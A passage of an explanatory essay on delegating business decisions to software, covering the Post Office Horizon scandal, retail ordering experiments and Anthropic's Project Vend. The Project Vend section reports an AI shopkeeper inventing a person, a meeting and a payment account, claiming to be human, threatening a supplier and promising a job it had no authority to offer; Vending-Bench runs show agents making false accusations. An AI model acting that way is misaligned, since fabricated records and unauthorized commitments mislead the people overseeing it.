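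Fujitsu's access to the accounts matters because the Post Office had wrongly told courts and subpostmasters that an innocent explanation for the shortfalls was impossible. The ruling does not mean that Fujitsu staff caused most of the shortfalls by altering accounts, since ordinary bugs could cause them without anyone doing so.

### Contesting a shortfall

A subpostmaster could print reports of recent transactions, but the detailed entries were available in the branch for only a limited time, initially 42 days. The reports showed what Horizon had recorded but didn't explain why. Fujitsu held the full audit data and a log of known errors, and subpostmasters had no direct access to either. The Post Office could request audit data, but had to pay extra if it exceeded the annual number of requests allowed by its contract.

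Pamela Stubbs, who ran a branch in Berkshire, asked the Post Office to investigate her shortfalls, and her member of parliament supported her. The Post Office asked Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, whether the system worked, and passed on its answer. Fraser said in *Post Office Group Litigation*, his March 2019 ruling on the contracts, that the investigation seemed to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", and that he did not regard this as an investigation in any normal sense.

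The ruling rejected the Post Office's reading of the standard contract. Subpostmasters were liable only for real losses that fell within its terms, and the Post Office had to prove those losses. Fraser also held that the Post Office had a duty to investigate shortfalls fairly and to act in good faith.

Those duties imply most of the requirements for a workable right to contest a figure. The person contesting it must be able to see the transactions behind it, and collection should stop while someone other than the supplier investigates. Comparing complaints across branches would also help. The postmistress at Dalmellington knew about one £24,000 shortfall, but Fujitsu's log showed that hers was at least the fifth case in two months.

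British data protection law gives people a right to contest some important decisions that a computer makes alone. That right might not have helped subpostmasters much, because a Post Office employee was normally involved before Horizon's figure became a demand for money, so on paper a person had made the decision. The Post Office later added a button to Horizon for disputing a discrepancy. This is more direct, but its value depends on what happens after someone presses it.

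### Why a small error rate was not reassuring

Horizon processed an enormous number of transactions correctly, and some branches lost money through theft or clerks' mistakes. But Fraser rejected the statistical argument of the Post Office's expert witness that bugs were too rare to explain more than a small part of the claimants' shortfalls.

Even with a low error rate, a large share of the shortfalls a system reports can be false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 branches close their accounts each month and Horizon creates a large false shortfall in two of them. It is right in 99.98% of cases. If theft and human error cause large real shortfalls in another six branches, a quarter of the month's eight large shortfalls are false. Anyone investigating a shortfall needs to know that it is a quarter, because only branches with a shortfall are under suspicion.

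With these numbers, the Post Office would wrongly pursue 24 people a year while truthfully saying that its system was almost always accurate. The actual proportion of shortfalls that were false is unknown, and the Post Office could not have calculated it without investigating the shortfalls.

Fraser considered the original Horizon not remotely robust, its 2010 replacement somewhat better, and the 2017 version far more robust. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry took his view of the 2017 version as its starting point, but warned in 2025 that evidence from Fujitsu and current users may no longer fully support it.

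### Convictions and compensation

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales until autumn 2013. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it stood to receive any money the defendant repaid. Public prosecutors handled the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts convicted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The inquiry estimates that courts acquitted about 7.5% of those prosecuted.

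In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, but many people had not appealed, and hearing hundreds of cases one at a time would have taken years. Parliament instead passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences if they met set conditions, including that the person had worked in a branch that used Horizon. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar law soon afterwards.

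The Act does not require anyone to examine the evidence in each case, so it may have cleared some people who did steal. The government accepted that risk, and it is hard to see a better option at that point, because the evidence that could have separated the guilty from the innocent was incomplete, many years old, or came from Horizon.

Far more people paid shortfalls than went to court. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts compensation at about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000 each. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) attributes £387 million of the £1,666 million total at that date to the two schemes for people with convictions. The government is also compensating users of Capture, an accounting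 program that some branches used before Horizon.

Some of the worst affected went to prison or became bankrupt. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that the inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, covers 13 cases of suicide. The volume concentrates on the human harm and on compensation. It also finds that the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate, but leaves the detailed evidence for later.

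Williams (2026) said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". They had not appeared by mid-November 2026. The police are focusing on 15 suspects and do not expect their files to be ready for charging decisions before late 2027.

### The presumption that the computer was working

From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed that section with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. English criminal courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

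The repeal followed a 1997 recommendation from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. The Commission was concerned that prosecutors had to prove ordinary machines worked even when nobody had suggested a fault, and that no single witness could vouch for every part of a large system. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by someone entering wrong data. That view fairly describes many faults in a shop till, and defendants could still challenge the machine's reliability after the repeal.

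Horizon did not fit that description, because a subpostmaster might notice that the accounts were wrong but could not see whether the cause was software, theft or a mistake at the counter. In 2020 Peter Ladkin and three other computer scientists argued that the Commission's premise was wrong for complex software, which can work correctly for months and then fail under an unusual combination of conditions.

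The presumption also means that a defendant needs evidence that the other side holds. In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress from Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office's lawyers had received Fujitsu's note on the receipts and payments mismatch a few days before the trial, but nobody gave it to her defence. That bug belonged to the new version of Horizon and could not have caused her earlier shortfalls, but the note would still have helped her challenge the claim that Horizon was reliable. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

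The old rule might not have saved her. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Fujitsu's witnesses also stated, in a standard paragraph worded much like section 69, that the system had been operating properly. Bringing back a certificate might have produced more signatures of the kind Knight's chief executive gave in good faith.

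A more useful reform would require the party relying on a system to disclose its error logs, change records and audit reports before the court presumes that the system worked correctly. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a similar reform to the government. A disclosure requirement is harder to satisfy with a formulaic statement, though it would add costs and give some guilty defendants many irrelevant faults to cite.

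In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as an accounting shortfall, from routine digital material such as text messages or breathalyser readings. Parliament had not changed the law when the call for evidence closed that April. The distinction is awkward because breathalysers also contain software, but treating them like a national accounting system would bring back many of the problems that led to the repeal.

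### Who paid for the errors

The Post Office clearly failed the first two tests of control. It could not reliably say how much cash its branches should have held, and it could not explain many of the shortfalls for which it charged people. The third test is less straightforward. Switching off Horizon would have closed the counters, but the Post Office could have stopped the harm at any time by ceasing to collect disputed debts and bring prosecutions. It did not do so for more than a decade.

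Knight's losses forced it to act within an hour, and Zillow's write-down led it to close its home-buying business. By contrast, if a subpostmaster paid £24,000 to cover a false shortfall, the Post Office ended up with £24,000 more than it was owed. The error would not appear as a loss in its accounts, and every repayment could look like evidence that the controls were working.

Postmasters bore the losses and had the strongest reason to find the faults, but they lacked the data and authority to investigate. When the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its report, Post Office chair Nigel Railton admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). By then, taxpayers were funding most of the compensation through the government.

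## Automated ordering that worked, and what happened when people overrode it

The firms described so far drew attention because something went wrong. Many others let software order their stock without any trouble that ends up in the news or in court, so a list of failures makes delegation look worse than it is. A fairer test compares software and people making the same kind of decision at the same firm. In the few such tests, the software often did better, though people did better on some products.

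The simplest argument for automating decisions is their volume. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a British retailer whose four forecasters had to make more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If each worked 40 hours, they had about 22 seconds per forecast. A drug company in the same research held 17 forecast review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. Software applies the same rule to every product and costs almost nothing to rerun.

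Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Amazon's retail division had, over several years, moved forecasting, ordering and some price negotiation from managers to software under an initiative called "hands off the wheel". At Zalando, a large European online shop, algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers watch and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. Large firms would probably not keep systems that lost money for years, but both companies had many other reasons to prosper, so measuring the software's effect takes an experiment.

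### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers

Business school professors Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American car-parts retailer whose head-office buyers, called merchants, chose which parts each shop should stock. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why these choices are difficult. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and the retailer's stock turns over only about once a year. Customers with a broken car won't wait for a back order, so a shop without the part loses the sale.

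The retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. The tool flagged parts that a shop should stop carrying, but it did not place orders. The merchants could overrule it, and did so more than half the time.

For a year, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% or so of the shops concerned for each part, and let the merchants' decisions stand in the others. Because the shops were chosen at random, a difference in profit could not come from the merchants having, say, protected parts in the busiest locations.

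In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. This figure applies only to parts that the tool had flagged, not to the company's overall profit. Merchants could override the tool only by keeping parts it had marked for removal, so the experiment did not test whether they are good at spotting parts that the tool wrongly keeps.

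For parts that were new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history from which to forecast, but merchants could draw on their regular conversations with manufacturers such as Bosch. Manufacturers see early which parts are failing because dealers do the repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts directly from the manufacturers.

New parts were too few to reverse the overall loss. Suppose, for illustration, that they brought in 3% of the profit on flagged parts. A 23% gain on them would add about 0.7% to the total, so overrides on older parts would have to reduce the total by about 6.5% to produce the overall loss. In that case, a retailer that allowed overrides only for new parts would keep the 0.7% gain and avoid the 6.5% loss.

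### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A second experiment, apparently with the same retailer, produced the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used its own forecast without intervention. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, they report that the merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% on average.

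The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues gives the average squared error of the forecasts, scaled so that products sold in many shops and in few can be compared:

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Half that earned the most | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Half that earned the least | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
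| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The merchants again helped most with new products. They also improved the forecasts for the products that earned the most, but probably did nothing for the rest, since the increase in the second row is small enough to be chance. About 97% of the net financial benefit came from the top fifth of products, which had earned about 83% of the gross profit the year before. The merchants' changes reduced profits on some of the low earners.

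Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts of 79% of the low earners and 82% of the high earners. Kesavan and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation, because a merchant has more reason to think hard about a product that brings in a lot of money.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. In the first, merchants made the final decision on each flagged part. In the second, they supplied an estimate of demand and the software calculated the rest. A merchant may be right that a part will sell better than the software predicts and still keep it in too many shops. The products also differed, since the first experiment covered only parts that the tool had predicted would sell badly. Nobody has compared letting merchants veto the software's decisions with letting them change its forecasts on the same products, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

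### Supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days

An automated system can also be wrong because its designers left out a cost. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied a supermarket chain where software proposed orders and shop managers could change them. They compared orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 item-shop combinations across five shops.

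The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. Suppose a shop's staff can unpack 300 cases a day, and the software schedules 200 cases for Thursday and 400 for Friday. A manager who moves 100 cases to Thursday holds slightly more stock overnight, but her staff can shelve everything on Friday. Her change looks like a mistake if the software counts only the cost of ordering and holding stock.

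Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded from the pattern of changes that the managers were improving on the software by accounting for the work of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the software left out. How much the managers changed orders depended on factors such as shelf space and the size of a case compared with daily sales, which suggests they were making changes systematically. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the changes at random.

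The researchers then built a rule from the managers' behaviour and applied it to the software's proposals. The rule spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The managers had found a real fault in the software, but with the rule in place, the shop no longer needed a person to correct it every day.

Managers elsewhere have made changes that look less useful. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk on a field experiment with store managers, describes managers who repeatedly postponed orders that the system recommended and hurried to place orders that it did not. The talk's summary attributes this to managers' biases. It is hard to be sure of that without profit figures, because the supermarket managers would also have looked biased if judged only by how closely they followed the software.

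### Which changes to a forecast help

Most of the evidence on human adjustments concerns demand forecasts, because firms record the software's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the eventual sales. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and the retailer with four forecasters. Adjustments improved average accuracy at the three manufacturers and reduced it at the retailer.

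The manufacturers' forecasters changed most of what the software gave them. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), puts the share at between 61% and 92%, and at only 8% to 14% for the retailer's two groups of products. The paper also gives the manufacturers' errors as a percentage of actual sales:

| Adjustment | Measure of error | Software's forecast | After adjustment |
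|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Average | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Upward | Median | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | Average | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Downward | Median | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Downward adjustments to the software's forecasts reduced both the median and the average error. Upward adjustments reduced the median error slightly, but some were so inaccurate that they raised the average. About a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts sales of 600 units, the forecaster raises the figure to 650, and the company sells 580.

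They blame optimism, especially about sales promotions, which the marketing department has its own reasons to talk up. The forecasters' adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

The measure exaggerates the contrast, however. A forecast of 50 when the company sells 10 is an error of 400%, while a forecast of 10 when it sells 50 is an error of 80%, though both are wrong by 40 units. Percentage errors therefore penalize forecasts that are too high much more than those that are too low. For a business that loses more from an empty shelf than from a surplus, the ban could be a bad policy even if it improved the accuracy figures. Fildes and Goodwin thought the ban would be unrealistic for most companies.

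Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made no difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. They suspect that forecasters made some of the small changes just to show that they were still doing their job.

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average forecast error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales, so they might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 as a precaution. In effect, they were adding safety stock by hand. If an ordering program treated 550 as expected demand and added its own safety stock, the shop would buy safety stock twice.

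Their software was not very accurate either. At the retailer, both the software's forecasts and the adjusted ones were less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest week's. Forecasters there had reason to distrust the system, but raising its forecasts made them worse.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This contrasts with the car-parts merchants' success, but the merchants had unusually good contacts, and most of their benefit came from a fifth of the products.

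### The trouble with a human supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that are too difficult to automate. One of those parts is taking over when the automation fails. This weakens the usual assurance from firms that delegate ordering that a person is still watching and can step in.

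Operators who no longer run a plant themselves lose the skill through lack of practice, and they need it only when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. People also find it almost impossible to watch closely for long when very little changes. And if a firm chose the software because it makes better decisions than people do, the supervisor can't easily tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

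The argument applies fairly well to ordering. A buyer who places her own orders learns which suppliers deliver late and which pack sizes cause confusion. Ten years after the firm automates her job, her successor may know how to approve an order on the screen but not what a sensible one looks like. The first supervisors learned the work before the firm automated it, so the firm can rely on their experience for years without noticing that newer staff aren't gaining it.

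Experiments have also found that people rely too much on a computer's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

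But the people in the ordering studies intervened too much. The car-parts merchants rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations, and the food company's forecasters changed about nine forecasts in ten. One likely reason is that people form their own theories about sales graphs, whereas volunteers in a flight simulator have none about the engine. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had an explanation for almost every movement in sales, including the random ones.

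The same reviewers can change some forecasts needlessly and fail to check others. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers in review meetings tend to adjust the forecasts that come up early and approve the later ones without review as they tire. An approval step can therefore produce many rejections to show an auditor and still miss an order that should have been stopped.

### Competition and the removal of people

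If human supervision costs money and sometimes reduces profits, competition should push firms to get rid of it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, buy and take part. As AI systems take over more of those roles, economies and governments need people less. Each replacement may be sensible for the firm that makes it, and a firm that refuses will lose business to cheaper or faster competitors. People could lose most of their influence this way even if no system seizes it and no one chooses the result.

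The supermarket study shows one such step on a small scale. The managers had knowledge the software lacked, the researchers turned it into a rule, and the rule did better than the managers. A chain that adopted the rule would have less reason to let managers change orders, so new managers would have less chance to discover what else the software had left out.

Competition does not always favour removing people. The car-parts retailer earned 4.92% more with its merchants' forecasts than without them, so a competitor that dismissed its merchants to save money might well have ended up worse off. A firm can also delegate a task without giving up control. A shop owner whose software reorders paint correctly has more time to decide what sort of shop to run, and probably knows more about her stock than she did when a careless clerk ordered it.

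This reply is partly right, but it depends on people continuing to have something profitable to add and on the firm noticing when it has removed too many of them. A firm can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster like Knight Capital's from its average profit in a normal year, and it has even less reason to notice if somebody else pays for the errors, as subpostmasters did. Evidence from a few retailers cannot settle a claim about whole economies, but it does show that the pressure varies a great deal between products, even within a single firm.

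### Information and noise

Any change to a forecast brings some error of its own, so a manager who knows something useful can still make the forecast worse. Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 20 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and a manager always moves it by 20. The error disappears when she picks the right direction and grows to 40 when she picks the wrong one. Statisticians usually square errors so that large misses count for more. The software's squared error is always 400 and hers is either 0 or 1,600, so she has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error.

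If she moves the forecast by only 10 units, she has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. A cautious manager can therefore help with weaker information, though she also gains less when she is right. Upward adjustments smaller than the median went in the right direction 55% of the time at the British manufacturers and 36% at the British retailer.

Kesavan and colleagues give the general rule:

variance of the adjusted forecast's error = variance of the software's error + variance of the adjustment + 2 × covariance of the two

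The covariance between the software's error and the manager's adjustment is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment reduces the error variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half the adjustment's variance. In the second car-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the error variance and their information removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. The average change was close to zero, so the merchants were not just correcting a forecast that was always too low or too high.

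That kind of correction requires no knowledge of the product, like the overlays Zillow added to its pricing staff's figures. It is better to make such a correction once, in the software, where others can see it.

An override is most likely to add information when the person can name a fact the software doesn't have. The merchants had heard from suppliers which new parts were failing. A Target Canada shop assistant could see an empty shelf that the stock record showed as full, which would have justified an order however good the forecasting model was. A person might also know about a promotion next month or a competitor about to close. An override probably adds noise if it is based on last week's sales, a feeling that the figure looks low, or a target the person has to meet.

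Firms rarely keep the records needed to tell the two apart. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A good record would have shown the car-parts retailer how the parts that merchants saved went on to sell, but the retailer also needed the shops where it ignored the merchants, so that it could compare sales.

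## Project Vend: a language model runs an office shop, 2025

Project Vend was an experiment in which a language model ran a small shop in San Francisco in the spring of 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran the experiment in its own office with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Unlike shoppers at the car-parts retailer, who never dealt with the software that helped decide what was on the shelves, the shop's customers could send messages to the model, and many of them talked it into a discount.

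Nearly everything known about the experiment comes from these two companies. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so, and a sequel, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), covers the months up to December. Both describe mistakes openly but give few financial figures. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, with its own employees as customers.

### The shop and its keeper

The shop consisted of a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. An AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran it using the Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said that the storeroom held about 30 of each product and that Claudius should not order far more than that. This was advice to the model, whereas a limit in the ordering software would block an order for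 300.

Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could search the web and change the prices at the checkout. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at a time, so Anthropic gave Claudius tools for writing and looking up notes, which it used to track the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

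Andon Labs staff did the physical work of restocking the fridge for an hourly fee and answered Claudius's questions for free. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

Claudius could not pay for stock, so a person had to make each purchase. But Anthropic had delegated selling in the strict sense, because Claudius could cut prices or grant discounts without approval. Human involvement in purchasing seems to have been a weak check too, presumably because the aim was to see how Claudius would manage.

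### How the shop lost money

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had asked for, started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused orders for sensitive items.

Claudius's most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost. It bought a large number of cubes and then priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

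Discounts reduced the shop's profits more gradually. Claudius gave discount codes to customers who asked for them on Slack, and other people then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. On a drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3 (invented figures), that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out that about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

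For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say whether any money was misdirected. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer mentioned this. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

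Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

### The two days when it claimed to be a person

On 31 March 2025 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

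The next morning, 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes soon described a meeting, which never took place, where the security staff explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

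Anthropic does not know what caused this episode or why it ended. No large loss seems to have followed. For bookkeeping, the imaginary meeting is more worrying than the blazer, because Claudius recorded it in the same kind of notes that held the shop's balance, and someone reading only those notes could not have told which entries were true.

### New models, tools and procedures

In phase two, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also made changes that match most of the earlier mistakes fairly closely:

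| Mistake | Likely cause | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing metal cubes below cost | No check on cost before quoting a price | The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid |
| Granting discounts and gifts on request | Training to be helpful | Firmer instructions and a supervising agent |
| Bringing back abandoned discount codes | Weak memory, and the same training | Firmer instructions and a reminder tool |
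| Inventing a payment account | The model made up a detail | A tool that created payment links |
| Ignoring the $100 offer | No system for following up requests | A database of customers, suppliers and orders |

Anthropic suggested several of these causes itself, but did not test them one at a time.

One of the most effective changes was instructing Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. In phase one, it would answer such requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic commented that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters".

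Anthropic also added a second shopkeeping agent, Clothius, to design and order custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that let staff add logos themselves.

The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Andon Labs was also expanding, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents making all the business decisions.

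Loss-making weeks at Anthropic's shops largely disappeared as phase two went on. The company credits the new procedures and research tools, better instructions, and the division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It also admits that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the software had not changed. Because the models, tools, instructions and customers' habits all changed over the same months, it is impossible to tell from the results how much each contributed.

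### One AI agent supervising another

Phase two also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

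Trading discounts for refunds can easily lose money. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $10 if the customer keeps the item. A supervisor who cuts discounts from 100 to 20 saves $160, but if refunds rise from 10 to 30, the extra refunds cost $200. Anyone judging Cash by the number of discounts would think it was doing well, much as Target Canada's in-stock figures looked healthy while the replenishment function was switched off. Anthropic thought the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

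Cash was supposed to approve every financial decision, but its arithmetic was also unreliable. In the message about approvals, it gave the shop's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, though the $64 error did no harm. On some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that Cash and Claudius had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually reduced these exchanges.

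Anthropic attributes Cash's poor results to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing many of its weaknesses. For example, if Claudius proposed 100 bad deals, an independent reviewer might miss 10, while a reviewer with the same blind spots might miss 80, and each of those would be recorded as approved. Separating duties gives little protection when the reviewer shares the blind spots of the agent it reviews. Giving Clothius a different job seems to have worked better than giving Cash authority over Claudius's job.

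An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. If the market price in January was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Neither agent noticed that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the ban.

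The contract was also a bad risk for such a small shop. With onions at $1.50 a pound, the shop would have owed $340, and the amount it could owe had no upper limit. A stock count would not have revealed this debt, because the shop would never have held any onions.

After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the rate was well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had kept humans in control of payments, but the agents still made promises on the shop's behalf.

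### The newsroom trial

As its own employees lost interest in testing the shop, Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how a shopkeeping agent and a chief executive agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in "financial ruin". Anthropic's report mentions that the reporters persuaded Claudius to give them free goods, but leaves the financial result for the newspaper to report.

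The reporters were trying to make the shop fail, so the trial is a poor guide to how much the shop would lose with ordinary customers. But it is the closest thing to an outside test of Project Vend, and phase two's improvements evidently did not protect the shop from determined strangers. A real shop also has to expect that if one customer discovers how to get things for free, others will hear about it.

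### The simulated shop

Andon Labs built a simulated vending business before it opened a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the company's founders, describes how the simulation works.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them its orders, and another language model writes their replies. Each day a program calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the month and the weather. For example, if a drink sells ten a day at $2 and each 1% price increase reduces sales by 1.2%, charging $2.50 would reduce sales to about seven a day. A run lasts for 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale price.

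Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at $907 and a person at $844. The comparison with a human is weak, since only one person took part, for five hours and without having seen the task before. Sonnet's results also varied widely. Its worst run finished with $476, the starting money less twelve days' fees, and it increased its net worth in only three of the five runs.

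Every model had runs that collapsed, often because of a trivial misunderstanding. A supplier's email would give a delivery date, and the agent would try to put the goods in the machine that morning. If they arrived later in the day, the attempt failed. The agents only had to wait a few hours, but they often treated the failure as a crisis and never recovered.

In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the model wrote to the FBI to report the fee as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping $272.50 without delivering the goods, which had arrived, and demanded as much as $30,926.50 in compensation. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of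 using them.

The evidence that the agents failed because they ran out of memory is weak. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own did. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, versions with more memory did worse. The agents could have got the information they needed by checking the inventory again, but they had no routine for reconciling their orders with what was in the storeroom.

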